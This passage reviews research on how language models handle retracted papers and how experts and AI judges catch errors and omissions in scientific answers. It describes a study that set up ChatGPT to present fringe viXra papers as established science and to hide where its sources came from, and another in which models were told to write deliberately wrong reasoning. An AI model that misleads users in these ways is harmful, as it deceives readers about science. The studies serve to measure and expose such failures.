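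Asking directly about retraction helped only a little. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three newer models, running offline, on 161 of the retracted papers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models rarely called a sound paper retracted, but when they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 correctly identified a paper on near-ambient superconductivity as retracted, but attributed the retraction partly to fabricated data. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the researchers took and processed the measurements.

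The models could not make up for this by looking for errors in the text, because they reported errors in too many ordinary articles to single out the retracted ones. When Thelwall asked them to find clear errors of method in ordinary published articles, GPT-OSS reported some in 58% to 95% of articles, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 in nearly all. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found that some of the alleged errors were trivial or not errors.

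### What search and retraction lists add

Models that can search the web can look up retractions instead of relying on memory. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did not do so for any paper. The researchers suggest that such tools rely on databases that are slow to record retractions.

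Other tests also suggest that the databases are part of the problem. In June 2025, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. One tool, Consensus, cited 18 of them without a warning. After the company added retraction data from several sources, it cited five. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay found that the tool Undermind could flag a retracted paper only when the title in its database included the word "RETRACTED". OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools, which search the open web, handled the same paper well.

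*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) isolated the effect of such a label, using European Union law instead of science. Five models compared the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and chose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage carried its date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum", the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels nearly give the answer away, but so does a good retraction notice. Gracia's company develops tools for this kind of measurement, and an AI model did most of the study's reading and judging.

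Models may lack these labels because the labels are missing from their training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers and has no mention of the retraction for 79% of them.

With a list of retractions, a simple program can grade an answer's sources. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes this score:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

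An answer with 20 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 0.9. The calculation requires only public retraction records and a way to tell which citations the answer uses as support.

Such a program might do better than specialists, who also miss retractions. Gracia took a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that later works had cited 53% of them at least a year after the retraction. Some of those citations may have criticized the papers, but of the 24 that Gracia's AI reader could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

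Search is less reliable when a model has to weigh conflicting sources. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of tools for searching the medical literature. On questions about current guidelines, one raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, while the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the search found the right guideline, but a general web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly. NotebookLM failed in much the same way with the cuprate papers.

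### Views that changed without a notice

A machine can track a retraction or a revised review because somebody has recorded what changed and when. No such formal notice exists for s-wave pairing, so the formula in *Dead Science Walking* would give a perfect score to an answer that cited only the early papers.

Publication dates alone don't solve this, because the newest paper on a question may be wrong and an old one may still be the best. A model could work out how the view changed by reading the later papers and following the argument, as specialists did. But it would have no list to check the result against, so someone who knows the field would have to confirm it.

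### Fringe papers on two topics in physics

Claims that a field never accepted leave no record of this kind either, since journals don't retract what they never published. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots that treat such claims as established science.

Their sources came from viXra, a website that hosts papers outside the scientific mainstream. Two physicists on the team chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant but have no accepted theory that predicts it. The team uploaded each set to a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led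 back to viXra. The model needed no retraining, and choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

The physicists wrote eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Every mark for standard ChatGPT was 6 or higher, and every mark for the fringe versions was 2 or lower. The physicists had chosen the fringe papers themselves, and the paper doesn't mention blinding, but the gap is too wide for bias to explain much of it.

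One fringe answer shows what a lay reader would be up against. Asked whether the fine structure constant is related to the golden ratio, φ (about 1.618), the chatbot gave this formula for the constant's inverse:

360/φ² − 2/φ³ + 1/(3φ)⁵ = 137.035999...

The arithmetic is correct and the result matches the measured value to many digits, so checking the calculation would not reveal the problem. Both physicists gave the answer a score of zero because there is no known connection between the two numbers and the formula does not follow from any physical theory. Someone who can choose the constants and powers freely can match almost any number by trying enough combinations.

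Asked whether gravitational waves exist, the chatbot correctly answered yes but wrongly described them as something other than ripples in spacetime. The physicists' answer was yes to five of the six questions on this topic, and the chatbot also answered yes to those five. Checking only for a matching yes or no would have passed all five answers, although no mark was above 2. On the fine structure constant, the same check would have caught all five errors, because the chatbot answered yes each time and the physicists did not.

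Collins and colleagues write that the non-physicists among them could not have told the fringe answers from the standard ones without help. They did not test any other lay readers, and the answers contain some clues. One answer lists ten different origins for the fine structure constant, from knots in spacetime to the packing of spheres, and includes a prediction of 136.85 for its inverse, which is clearly wrong. The gravitational-wave answers openly depart from general relativity. Many answers also name the fringe papers' authors, so a suspicious reader could look them up.

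The team also did not ask an automated evaluator to grade the fringe answers. Standard ChatGPT would probably have flagged them, because its own answers broadly agreed with the physicists'. Mainstream views dominate the writing on both topics, so a model can often recognise a fringe claim without any list. An abandoned view that was once mainstream, such as s-wave pairing, is harder to detect because many respectable papers still support it.

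Models did worse when the error lay in the question. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write a paper on the supposed discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 by LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. Only one or two models objected that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, which is textbook knowledge. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's search to detect. Some might have caught these errors if they had been asked to check the claim rather than write the paper.

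## Scientists checking AI answers about their own papers and methods

Authors are among the people best placed to check an AI answer about their paper, because they know which results mattered and what the team tried first. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Anna Martin-Boyle of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues, three of them at NASA, had scientists question an AI system about their own papers. The researchers wanted to know which errors authors notice unprompted and which they notice only when told what to look for.

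### How the study worked

The researchers built a system that searches the papers for sentences resembling the question, adds key phrases from the best matches to the search, and repeats this until it has 60 sentences. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now about three years old, then writes an answer. The researchers told it to use only the sentences supplied, cite them, and say when those sentences were not enough.

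In the first phase, two of the NASA authors asked 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on every answer. One works on aircraft noise and the other on testing materials without damaging them. The two scientists and a model developer who specializes in language software then labelled the faults. The whole team, including a third scientist who had written no questions, sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

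In the second phase, ten other scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. They first commented aloud on the answers without seeing the categories. Then they worked through a checklist of more than 30 questions based on those categories, such as whether every detail of a citation was correct.

### What the authors noticed

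The table shows some of the more telling patterns and how many scientists out of ten raised each one before and after receiving the checklist. "Hallucination" here means plausible content that the system made up.

| Category | Error pattern | Unprompted | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| | Right in general, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| | Contradicts itself | 5 | 0 |
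| Hallucination | Invents technical content | 3 | not asked |
| | Invents or wrongly defines terms | 1 | 0 |
| | Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Incomplete answer | Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| | Lacks details | 8 | 1 |
| | Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| | Leaves events out of a timeline | 0 | 1 |
| Question interpretation | Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| | Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
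| Synthesis | Treats related papers separately | 8 | 1 |
| | Confuses the order of events | 0 | 0 |
| Formatting | Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| System failure | Limits of the model itself | 4 | not asked |

These are counts of scientists, not errors. Nobody independently established how many errors the 120 answers contained, so the counts don't give a detection rate. A zero may mean that the scientists missed an error or that their answers didn't contain it.

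The authors were good at noticing when an answer showed a misunderstanding of their work. One author asked about the main limitations of a method for modelling large numbers of satellites. The answer covered computing time and complexity but left out the exponential growth in the number of satellite combinations, which causes those problems. The author had a particular paragraph in mind and saw at once that the answer had not used it.

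They also caught some coherent errors. Asked what a diffractive optic is, the system said that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction. In another answer, the system took "BVI noise" to mean "Boundary Value Problem". The term refers to blade-vortex interaction, the noise a helicopter blade makes when it meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system built its explanation around the wrong type of sound source. Someone outside the field might have found that explanation convincing because it was consistent with the false definition.

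### The microphone array

One question in the first phase was how a team had done shake-down testing (early trials to reveal faults) on a microphone array before regular use. The system's answer gave a place and year for the tests. It also said that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing and that the sensors had been through extremes of temperature and humidity.

The scientist called this answer accurate but incomplete. It left out the main shakedown test, which came first and produced most of the lessons about improving the array. A reader might conclude that the array had worked almost perfectly from the start.

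The scientist labelled the answer incomplete and noted a chronological error. The developer labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". Martin-Boyle and colleagues present the chronological error as one the expert recognised and the developer missed.

The example is better evidence of how people classify a known fault than of who can find it. The developer recorded that something crucial was missing, and the scientist's extra label placed the missing test in a sequence. The researchers say the labels summarised the scientists' written comments, so the developer had probably already read that a test was missing. The scientists and the developer also both used a label for chronological misunderstandings, which suggests that the developer could recognise such errors elsewhere.

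The example also compares a scientist with a developer, and no AI judge graded these answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect that programs could check citations and notation but would struggle to detect missed main points, though they tested neither prediction. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, using hypotheses instead of answers, in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 5,259 scientists rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own preprints, and no AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings.

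In a second answer about microphones, the system described how the team had measured their performance. It correctly listed four measurements (sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and background noise) but left out the sound frequency and pressure used for calibration, the calibration equipment and the test environment. The experts thought the list alone would mislead because the results depend on those conditions, but it would probably have looked complete to another reader.

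### What the authors overlooked

The two parts of the session differed most in how many scientists noticed invented citation details. One noticed them unprompted, after spotting a mistake in their own name. Eight noticed them with the checklist, according to the table, although the text names only five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists rarely checked citations unprompted because they were short of time and didn't know that language models make up references.

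With the checklist, the scientists also noticed page numbers and tables that did not exist, and papers that the system had left out. They had the knowledge to catch these errors but had not thought to look. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time they spent on the answers, because they always used the checklist second.

The checklist did not ask about invented technical content, because that pattern emerged only in the second phase. A scientist therefore had to notice the diffractive optic error unaided. Many of the scientists might also not finish such a checklist in ordinary work, since they found it tiring even in a study.

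The scientists checked answers selectively, comparing numbers, equations, tables and technical terms with the papers. Some mixed easy and hard questions, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether they would mislead the system. When an answer differed from what they expected, several considered whether their wording had caused it, and sometimes decided that the system's interpretation of the question was reasonable. This helps protect a system from unfair criticism, but it could also lead an expert to excuse an answer that missed the point.

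Most of the scientists also approved when the system stated that it could not answer, but such statements can be wrong. In the first phase, the system responded that the papers did not explicitly state what microphone design the team had developed, even though the purpose of the paper was to explain that design. An author would spot this error immediately, but another reader might mistake it for honesty.

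### Why omissions are hard to find

One of the ten scientists worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never know that an answer had skipped an important part of it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) explains why omissions in general are hard to notice. A reviewer can challenge a false statement on reading it, but has to think of a missing statement before noticing that it is absent. Even a person or machine that could judge any suggested item perfectly would miss the items that nobody suggested.

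Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 statements that the records did not support.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that AI judges perform badly here. The researchers, who work for an AI-evaluation company, prepared pairs of notes on medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered. An AI judge read the consultation transcript and graded each note. The researchers tried eight versions of the judge and counted how often it scored the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

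| Type of error | Flawed note scored lower |
|---|---|
| Fact added or altered | 79% to 94% |
| Fact removed | 50% to 63% |

In practice, a judge sees only one note, without a correct one for comparison. Tested this way, none of the eight versions could identify notes with omissions without also flagging too many sound ones. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not solve the problem. Two judges based on a Gemini model showed the same gap, although one did somewhat better on single notes.

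The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One procedure of this kind caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The second procedure ran with the model's reasoning switched on, while the original eight versions ran with it off, so reasoning may account for part of the gain.

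Doctors did not check the same full set of notes, so the experiment does not show that they would have done better than the AI judges. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. People may miss many omissions but, unlike the AI judges, not miss them more often than other errors.

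The judge in this experiment had a transcript containing every fact it needed. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models even more help by showing them both a document and a copy with parts deleted, and they still struggled to identify what was missing. A scientific answer can be harder to check because the missing fact may not be in any document the judge has.

### Omissions in newer systems

Mixtral is far behind current models, so the NASA results are weak evidence of how often today's systems make these mistakes. A more recent test suggests that leaving out a central point is still a problem. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles mentioning the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. NotebookLM, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running Claude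 Opus 5 each wrote a synthesis on ten themes, two of which concerned the origin of the plume's air.

Two specialists reviewed the results without knowing which tool had written each one. One of them, the lead author of a published review of the same articles, noticed that none of the tools had identified that Spain lies on the air's path from Africa, a point central to the debate about its origin.

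The reviewers also found that one synthesis described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the articles make the same mistake, but the plume was originally defined in 1968 as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the description against one of the mistaken articles would have seemed to confirm it. The specialists could reject it because they knew that some of the literature was wrong.

### Supplying a list of what matters

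An automated evaluator could find more omissions if it could estimate what specialists consider important. Lin and colleagues trained a model on clinicians' past summaries of hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. For a new AI-written summary, the model picks the 100 sentences from the notes that it ranks as most important, and an AI judge checks which of them the summary leaves out.

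In a test on 25 hospital stays, two clinicians examined up to ten suspected omissions per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general language model chose the important sentences instead.

This method needs thousands of examples of experts deciding what to include in a summary. Hospitals have them because clinicians routinely write summaries, but a small research field may have only a few review articles. Past summaries may also share the same gaps.

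Experts' answers to individual questions can have gaps too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared experts' and models' answers about papers on microbes and cancer. It counted an omission whenever a model left out something the experts had included. Most omissions were minor, except on questions about methods, where models often ignored sample size or possible errors in the paper. It also counted points that models correctly drew from the paper but the experts did not mention. An evaluator that treated the experts' answers as complete would not credit a model for those points or notice if another model missed them.

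### Specialists judging life cycle assessment answers

In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 22 short tasks in life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The tasks included factual questions, summaries and requests for citations, and the models had no web search or supplied documents. Experts had to decide for themselves what counted as misleading.

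Seventeen practitioners completed 168 reviews. The researchers asked for at least five years' experience but relied on reviewers to report this themselves. Reviewers did not see which model had written an answer. They first said whether it contained any inaccurate or misleading information. They then marked any citations as real, invented, irrelevant or impossible to check, and rated the answer's accuracy and explanation from 1 (poor) to 4 (expert).

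The reviewers answered yes to the first question in 37.2% of cases. The rate was 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 55.5% for Gemma 3 and 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These differences are uncertain because each model received only about 15 reviews on average, so three changed verdicts could move a model's rate by 20 percentage points. The survey also put DeepSeek-R1 at a disadvantage by showing its working and final answer as one continuous text, which confused reviewers. All these models are now well behind the best available.

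The overall figure is not entirely clear either. A chart of the same result counts 196 responses instead of 168, without explaining the difference.

Most of the NASA scientists overlooked invented references until they reached the checklist question about them. The life cycle reviewers, by contrast, had to draw a box around every citation and classify it, and they found that some models invented up to 40% of their citations. They marked no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Amazon or OpenAI models, but the samples were too small to show that these models never invent any.

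### Why reviewers called accurate answers misleading

In a trial before the main survey, reviewers said they might object to an accurate answer because of its explanation or formatting. A correct figure with a poor justification could therefore be counted the same way as a false figure. Because the question was yes-or-no, one small flaw in an otherwise good answer was also enough for a yes.

Judging by the accuracy ratings, the two questions seem to have measured different things. GPT-4.1 had a higher average accuracy rating than Llama 4 Maverick (2.81 versus 2.38), but Maverick was among the three models with the fewest objections and GPT-4.1 was not. This could be chance, since the samples are small, or reviewers may have objected to things other than factual mistakes.

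Donaldson and colleagues also write that around one in five answers contained factual errors, but they don't show how they reached this figure. If this figure and the 37.2% are both right, almost half of the reviewers' objections were to something other than a factual error. The survey results don't show how many of those objections concerned missing context, because "inaccurate" and "misleading" were combined in one question.

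### Whether "misleading" is a stable category

The life cycle study cannot show whether two specialists would call the same answers misleading, because only a handful of answers had more than one review. The researchers used the spread of each model's ratings as a substitute for a direct measure of agreement. But those ratings came from different tasks, so the spread mixes disagreement between reviewers with differences in answer quality.

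Published estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on which processes the study includes and what it assumes about soil. If an AI answer gives one figure without those assumptions, specialists who share them may find it acceptable while others may find it misleading.

The scientists in the NASA study also had different standards. Some wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount wordy. They might therefore disagree about whether an answer that leaves out a test procedure is misleading or suitably brief.

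Martin-Boyle and colleagues originally had several labels for misleading answers, including one for answers that misled because of a minor omission. They dropped all of these labels from the final categories, reasoning that "misleading" describes an effect that many kinds of error can have. This makes the categories easier to apply, because a reviewer can check whether a test is missing without guessing what a reader will think. But the categories no longer distinguish a harmless omission from one that changes a reader's conclusion.

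A reviewer could record that difference by writing down the wrong conclusion and the missing fact that would prevent it. For the microphone array, the conclusion might be that the equipment needed few improvements, and the missing fact is that an earlier test had produced most of the lessons. A second expert could then check whether the test took place and whether it mattered as much as the first expert said.

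Written standards can also make judgments of importance more consistent. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade how serious omissions were, the models barely agreed beyond chance. Two models using a written rubric agreed much more often, although this was a different pair grading different facts. A clinician from outside the study used the rubric on twelve findings and gave the same grade for nine and a neighbouring grade for the other three.

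A rubric can't establish whether readers would draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers could test that by showing the answer to people outside the field, asking what they conclude, and then asking again after adding the missing fact. Neither the NASA study nor the life cycle study did this, so their findings about misleading answers are based on what experts expect other readers to believe.

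## Literature reviews rated by experts and by AI judges

In some studies, unlike the NASA and life cycle studies, AI judges graded the same texts as experts. In most of these studies, graders chose the better of two texts or rated a text's quality, and were not asked to mark wrong claims. The results therefore show how far AI judges share experts' standards, but not how often graders detect wrong claims.

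### How LitReview Arena compares drafts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, compared literature reviews written by people with reviews written by nine AI systems, on topics from well-cited surveys of AI research. The 105 experts had experience writing AI papers, and the team matched them to topics using a questionnaire about their research and publications. Some matches may have been loose, because the average respondent claimed some expertise in about five of the eight broad fields listed.

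Each expert saw two drafts on the same topic side by side, in random order and without names. The expert picked the better draft, or called a tie or both bad, on five criteria:

- literature coverage: the draft cites the relevant papers, with few important omissions;
- claim support: the cited papers back up the draft's main claims;
- paper structure: the draft organises earlier work in a way that explains how approaches relate;
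- research suggestions: it identifies important gaps that are not obvious;
- overall utility: a researcher would prefer it as a starting point.

The team turned about 3,000 such judgments into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. On the usual version of this scale, the probability that draft A beats draft B depends only on the difference between their systems' ratings, R:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

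The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the results together, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Chess federations instead update ratings after every game. In Zhao and colleagues' settings for the game-by-game method, every system starts at 1,500, and a winner gains 32 points multiplied by the probability that it would lose.

The experts ranked human drafts first on all five criteria. On overall utility, human drafts were rated 1,669 and drafts by GPT-5.2, the best AI system, were rated 1,449. Given that gap, a human draft should be preferred to one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time. On claim support, the ratings were almost equal, at 1,566 for human drafts and 1,537 for GPT-5.2 drafts.

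### Where the judge and the experts disagreed

Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, whose own reviews were also graded earlier in the study. The judge's ratings on overall utility put GPT-5.2 first out of ten, at 2,490, and human drafts eighth, at 310. This clearly reversed the experts' order, but the size of the gap means little, because gaps between Bradley–Terry ratings can grow almost without limit when one side nearly always loses.

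The table shows how often graders agreed on individual comparisons and how closely three judges' rankings of the systems matched the experts' ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means both rankings put the systems in the same order, and 0 means the rankings have no relationship.

| Criterion | Two experts agreed | Qwen3 agreed with experts | Rank correlation, Qwen3 | Rank correlation, GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
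|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83% | 59% | 0.552 | 0.673 | 0.779 |
| Claim support | 56% | 55% | 0.442 | 0.370 | 0.609 |
| Paper structure | 64% | 60% | 0.467 | 0.721 | 0.704 |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 62% | 0.430 | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| Overall utility | 86% | 61% | 0.467 | 0.770 | 0.809 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Qwen3's ratings tracked experts' ratings moderately well on coverage, which mostly requires recognising the expected papers, and poorly on claim support and the other criteria. The rank correlations support this conclusion, but they cover only ten systems, so moving one system a few places can change them noticeably. In the published ratings, the correlation is even slightly higher for claim support (0.56) than for coverage (0.50).

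On individual comparisons, however, Qwen3 agreed with the experts about coverage far less often than they agreed with each other, but about claim support it agreed with them roughly as often. The judge may have been poor at checking citations, but the experts were not consistent enough to provide a standard for measuring it. Two experts who follow up different citations could easily reach different verdicts. The agreement percentages are also only roughly comparable, because the judge received half a point whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts.

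Most of the disagreement over rankings concerned the human drafts. Without them, the published overall utility ratings from Qwen3 and the experts rank the nine AI systems in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.97). A developer could therefore have used Qwen3 to choose between these systems, but not to find out whether any of them wrote as well as a person. Zhao and colleagues think that Qwen3 scored fluent, model-like writing as if it were high quality. The experts may have had the opposite bias, since an experienced reader can recognise human writing even when the names are hidden.

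Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on 74% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Their shared preferences made them look reliable, so checking one judge against the other would not have exposed the problem.

Two stronger judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came much closer to the experts' ranking on overall utility. But both did worst on claim support, which is the criterion closest to error detection and the one where experts also had trouble agreeing.

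Examples of expert judgments helped all the judges. Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge, a version that receives earlier comparisons with the experts' verdicts, chosen for similar topic or structure, and research gaps taken from human drafts. This raised Qwen3's correlation on overall utility from 0.467 to 0.792, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.809 to 0.976. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3's only to 0.634. Some of the improvement may come from the judge learning that experts prefer human drafts, which would improve the ranking even if the judge was no better at detecting unsupported claims.

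The experts' comments occasionally show what they noticed. In a comparison of reviews on the brain's dopamine reward system, one expert marked down Claude Opus 4.5's draft on coverage because it didn't explain that researchers have no unified account of how the circuit works. That omission could make the subject look more settled than it is. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether an AI judge also detected it.

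### Four experts and a structured analysis

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested whether experts notice the improvements that AI judges reward. A language model analysed collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, 758 in all. It wrote one version of its analysis in a single step and the other by following a structured pipeline that told it to bring out hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

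AI judges from three developers all scored the pipeline higher. Its advantage ranged from 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 7.6% to 26.9% with the open model GLM-5. When judges from two model families compared the analyses in pairs without a rubric, they preferred the pipeline's analysis 96.2% of the time, so the preference did not come from the scoring criteria.

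Four domain experts also compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-step analysis because it was more concrete and stayed closer to the facts. One preferred the pipeline for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had given the pipeline its highest marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the single-step analysis thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

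Four experts are enough to cast doubt on the AI judges' near-unanimous preference for the pipeline. If experts chose the pipeline 96% of the time, the chance that at most one of four would choose it is about 1 in 5,000. This estimate is rough because it treats each expert's overall opinion like one of the judges' pairwise choices. Four people are too few to show which version experts generally prefer, since one out of four is statistically compatible with a true preference for the pipeline anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The experts were also spread over three unrelated fields. The study's explanation, that judges mistake a field's common knowledge for insight, is plausible but needs a larger test. Newcomers to a field might also find that common knowledge useful.

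### Judges trained on scientists' ratings

The much larger study by Bao and colleagues gives a better estimate of how experts and AI judges differ. Scientists rated AI hypotheses based on their own preprints, producing 25,139 sets of ratings on novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and their willingness to pursue the idea.

The off-the-shelf judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, gave most hypotheses fairly high marks, while scientists marked weak ones harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely widened their range. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (7.30 versus 6.20 on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek R1). The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so it is unclear whether they would have disagreed. But *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern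 with research questions. Judges rated model-written questions as highly novel, while experts said that many imitated the form of a research gap without being very original.

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist and trained the model to give the higher-rated one a higher score, with a wider margin when the ratings were further apart. This uses the same Bradley–Terry model as LitReview Arena. On new pairs in biology, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the trained judge picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. A judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini, which could search the web, did so 43%, 41% and 55% of the time.

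The trained judge also beat a human benchmark of 61%, which is how often independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers, while the trained judge was predicting one scientist's preferences between short hypotheses. The trained judge still got about a third of the pairs wrong. The scientists' ratings are also opinions about mostly untested ideas that they knew an AI had written, so a judge trained on these ratings will learn the scientists' prejudices along with their knowledge.

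Newer AI judges do better without such training. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The exception was soundness, on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. The experts also agreed less on soundness than on the other criteria.

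*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar agreement between AI judges and experts on 50 research proposals. The two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This comparison favors the judges, because averaging two people's scores removes some random variation. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the judges came close to expert-level agreement but didn't quite reach it.

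Smaller studies differ on whether AI judges agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge matched 68% of individual experts' choices between research reports, more often than two experts agreed, but the study used only ten pairs of reports. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), an AI judge's quality scores for 20 ideas correlated at 0.307 with people's average scores, compared with 0.501 between the people.

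### Right answers with wrong reasons

Unlike answer matching, an AI judge can read the explanation behind a right answer, but it may still miss faults there.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models can detect these faults in their own work. They told each model to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with wrong reasoning, without hinting at the error. They then showed the model its response and asked whether the response had the right answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning. On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time, with a rate of 100% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-5. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average fell to 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23%. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges of medical notes, which detected altered facts better than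 missing ones.

These figures aren't detection rates, because no expert checked whether the explanations were wrong or incomplete. If GPT-5 wrote a sound explanation when it was supposed to write a wrong one, and then correctly called it sound, the test counted that as a failure. A yes always counted as a success, so a model that tends to answer yes to any question would score well without detecting any errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

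The researchers also had a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often across twelve tests of this kind tended to repeat more of those mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This link comes from comparing a handful of models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on it. The link still gives developers a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign that the work is correct.

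### When the experts were the weaker graders

Evidence from climate science is less favourable to experts. For *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) collected questions people had asked a climate chatbot. Forty academics, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, edited answers drafted with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model. The team compared the best edited answer to each question with answers that stronger models wrote without human help or web search.

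The AI judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, it received a rubric that Gemini had drafted and six senior academics had revised. (Other developers have judges apply criteria written by the scientist who posed the question.) It also received the results of an automatic check on whether each cited link existed. The academics graded many of the same pairs, and the senior group regraded 72 pairs on which the academics and the judge had disagreed. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

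| Source of answers | AI judge | Academics | Senior group, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Edited answers | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

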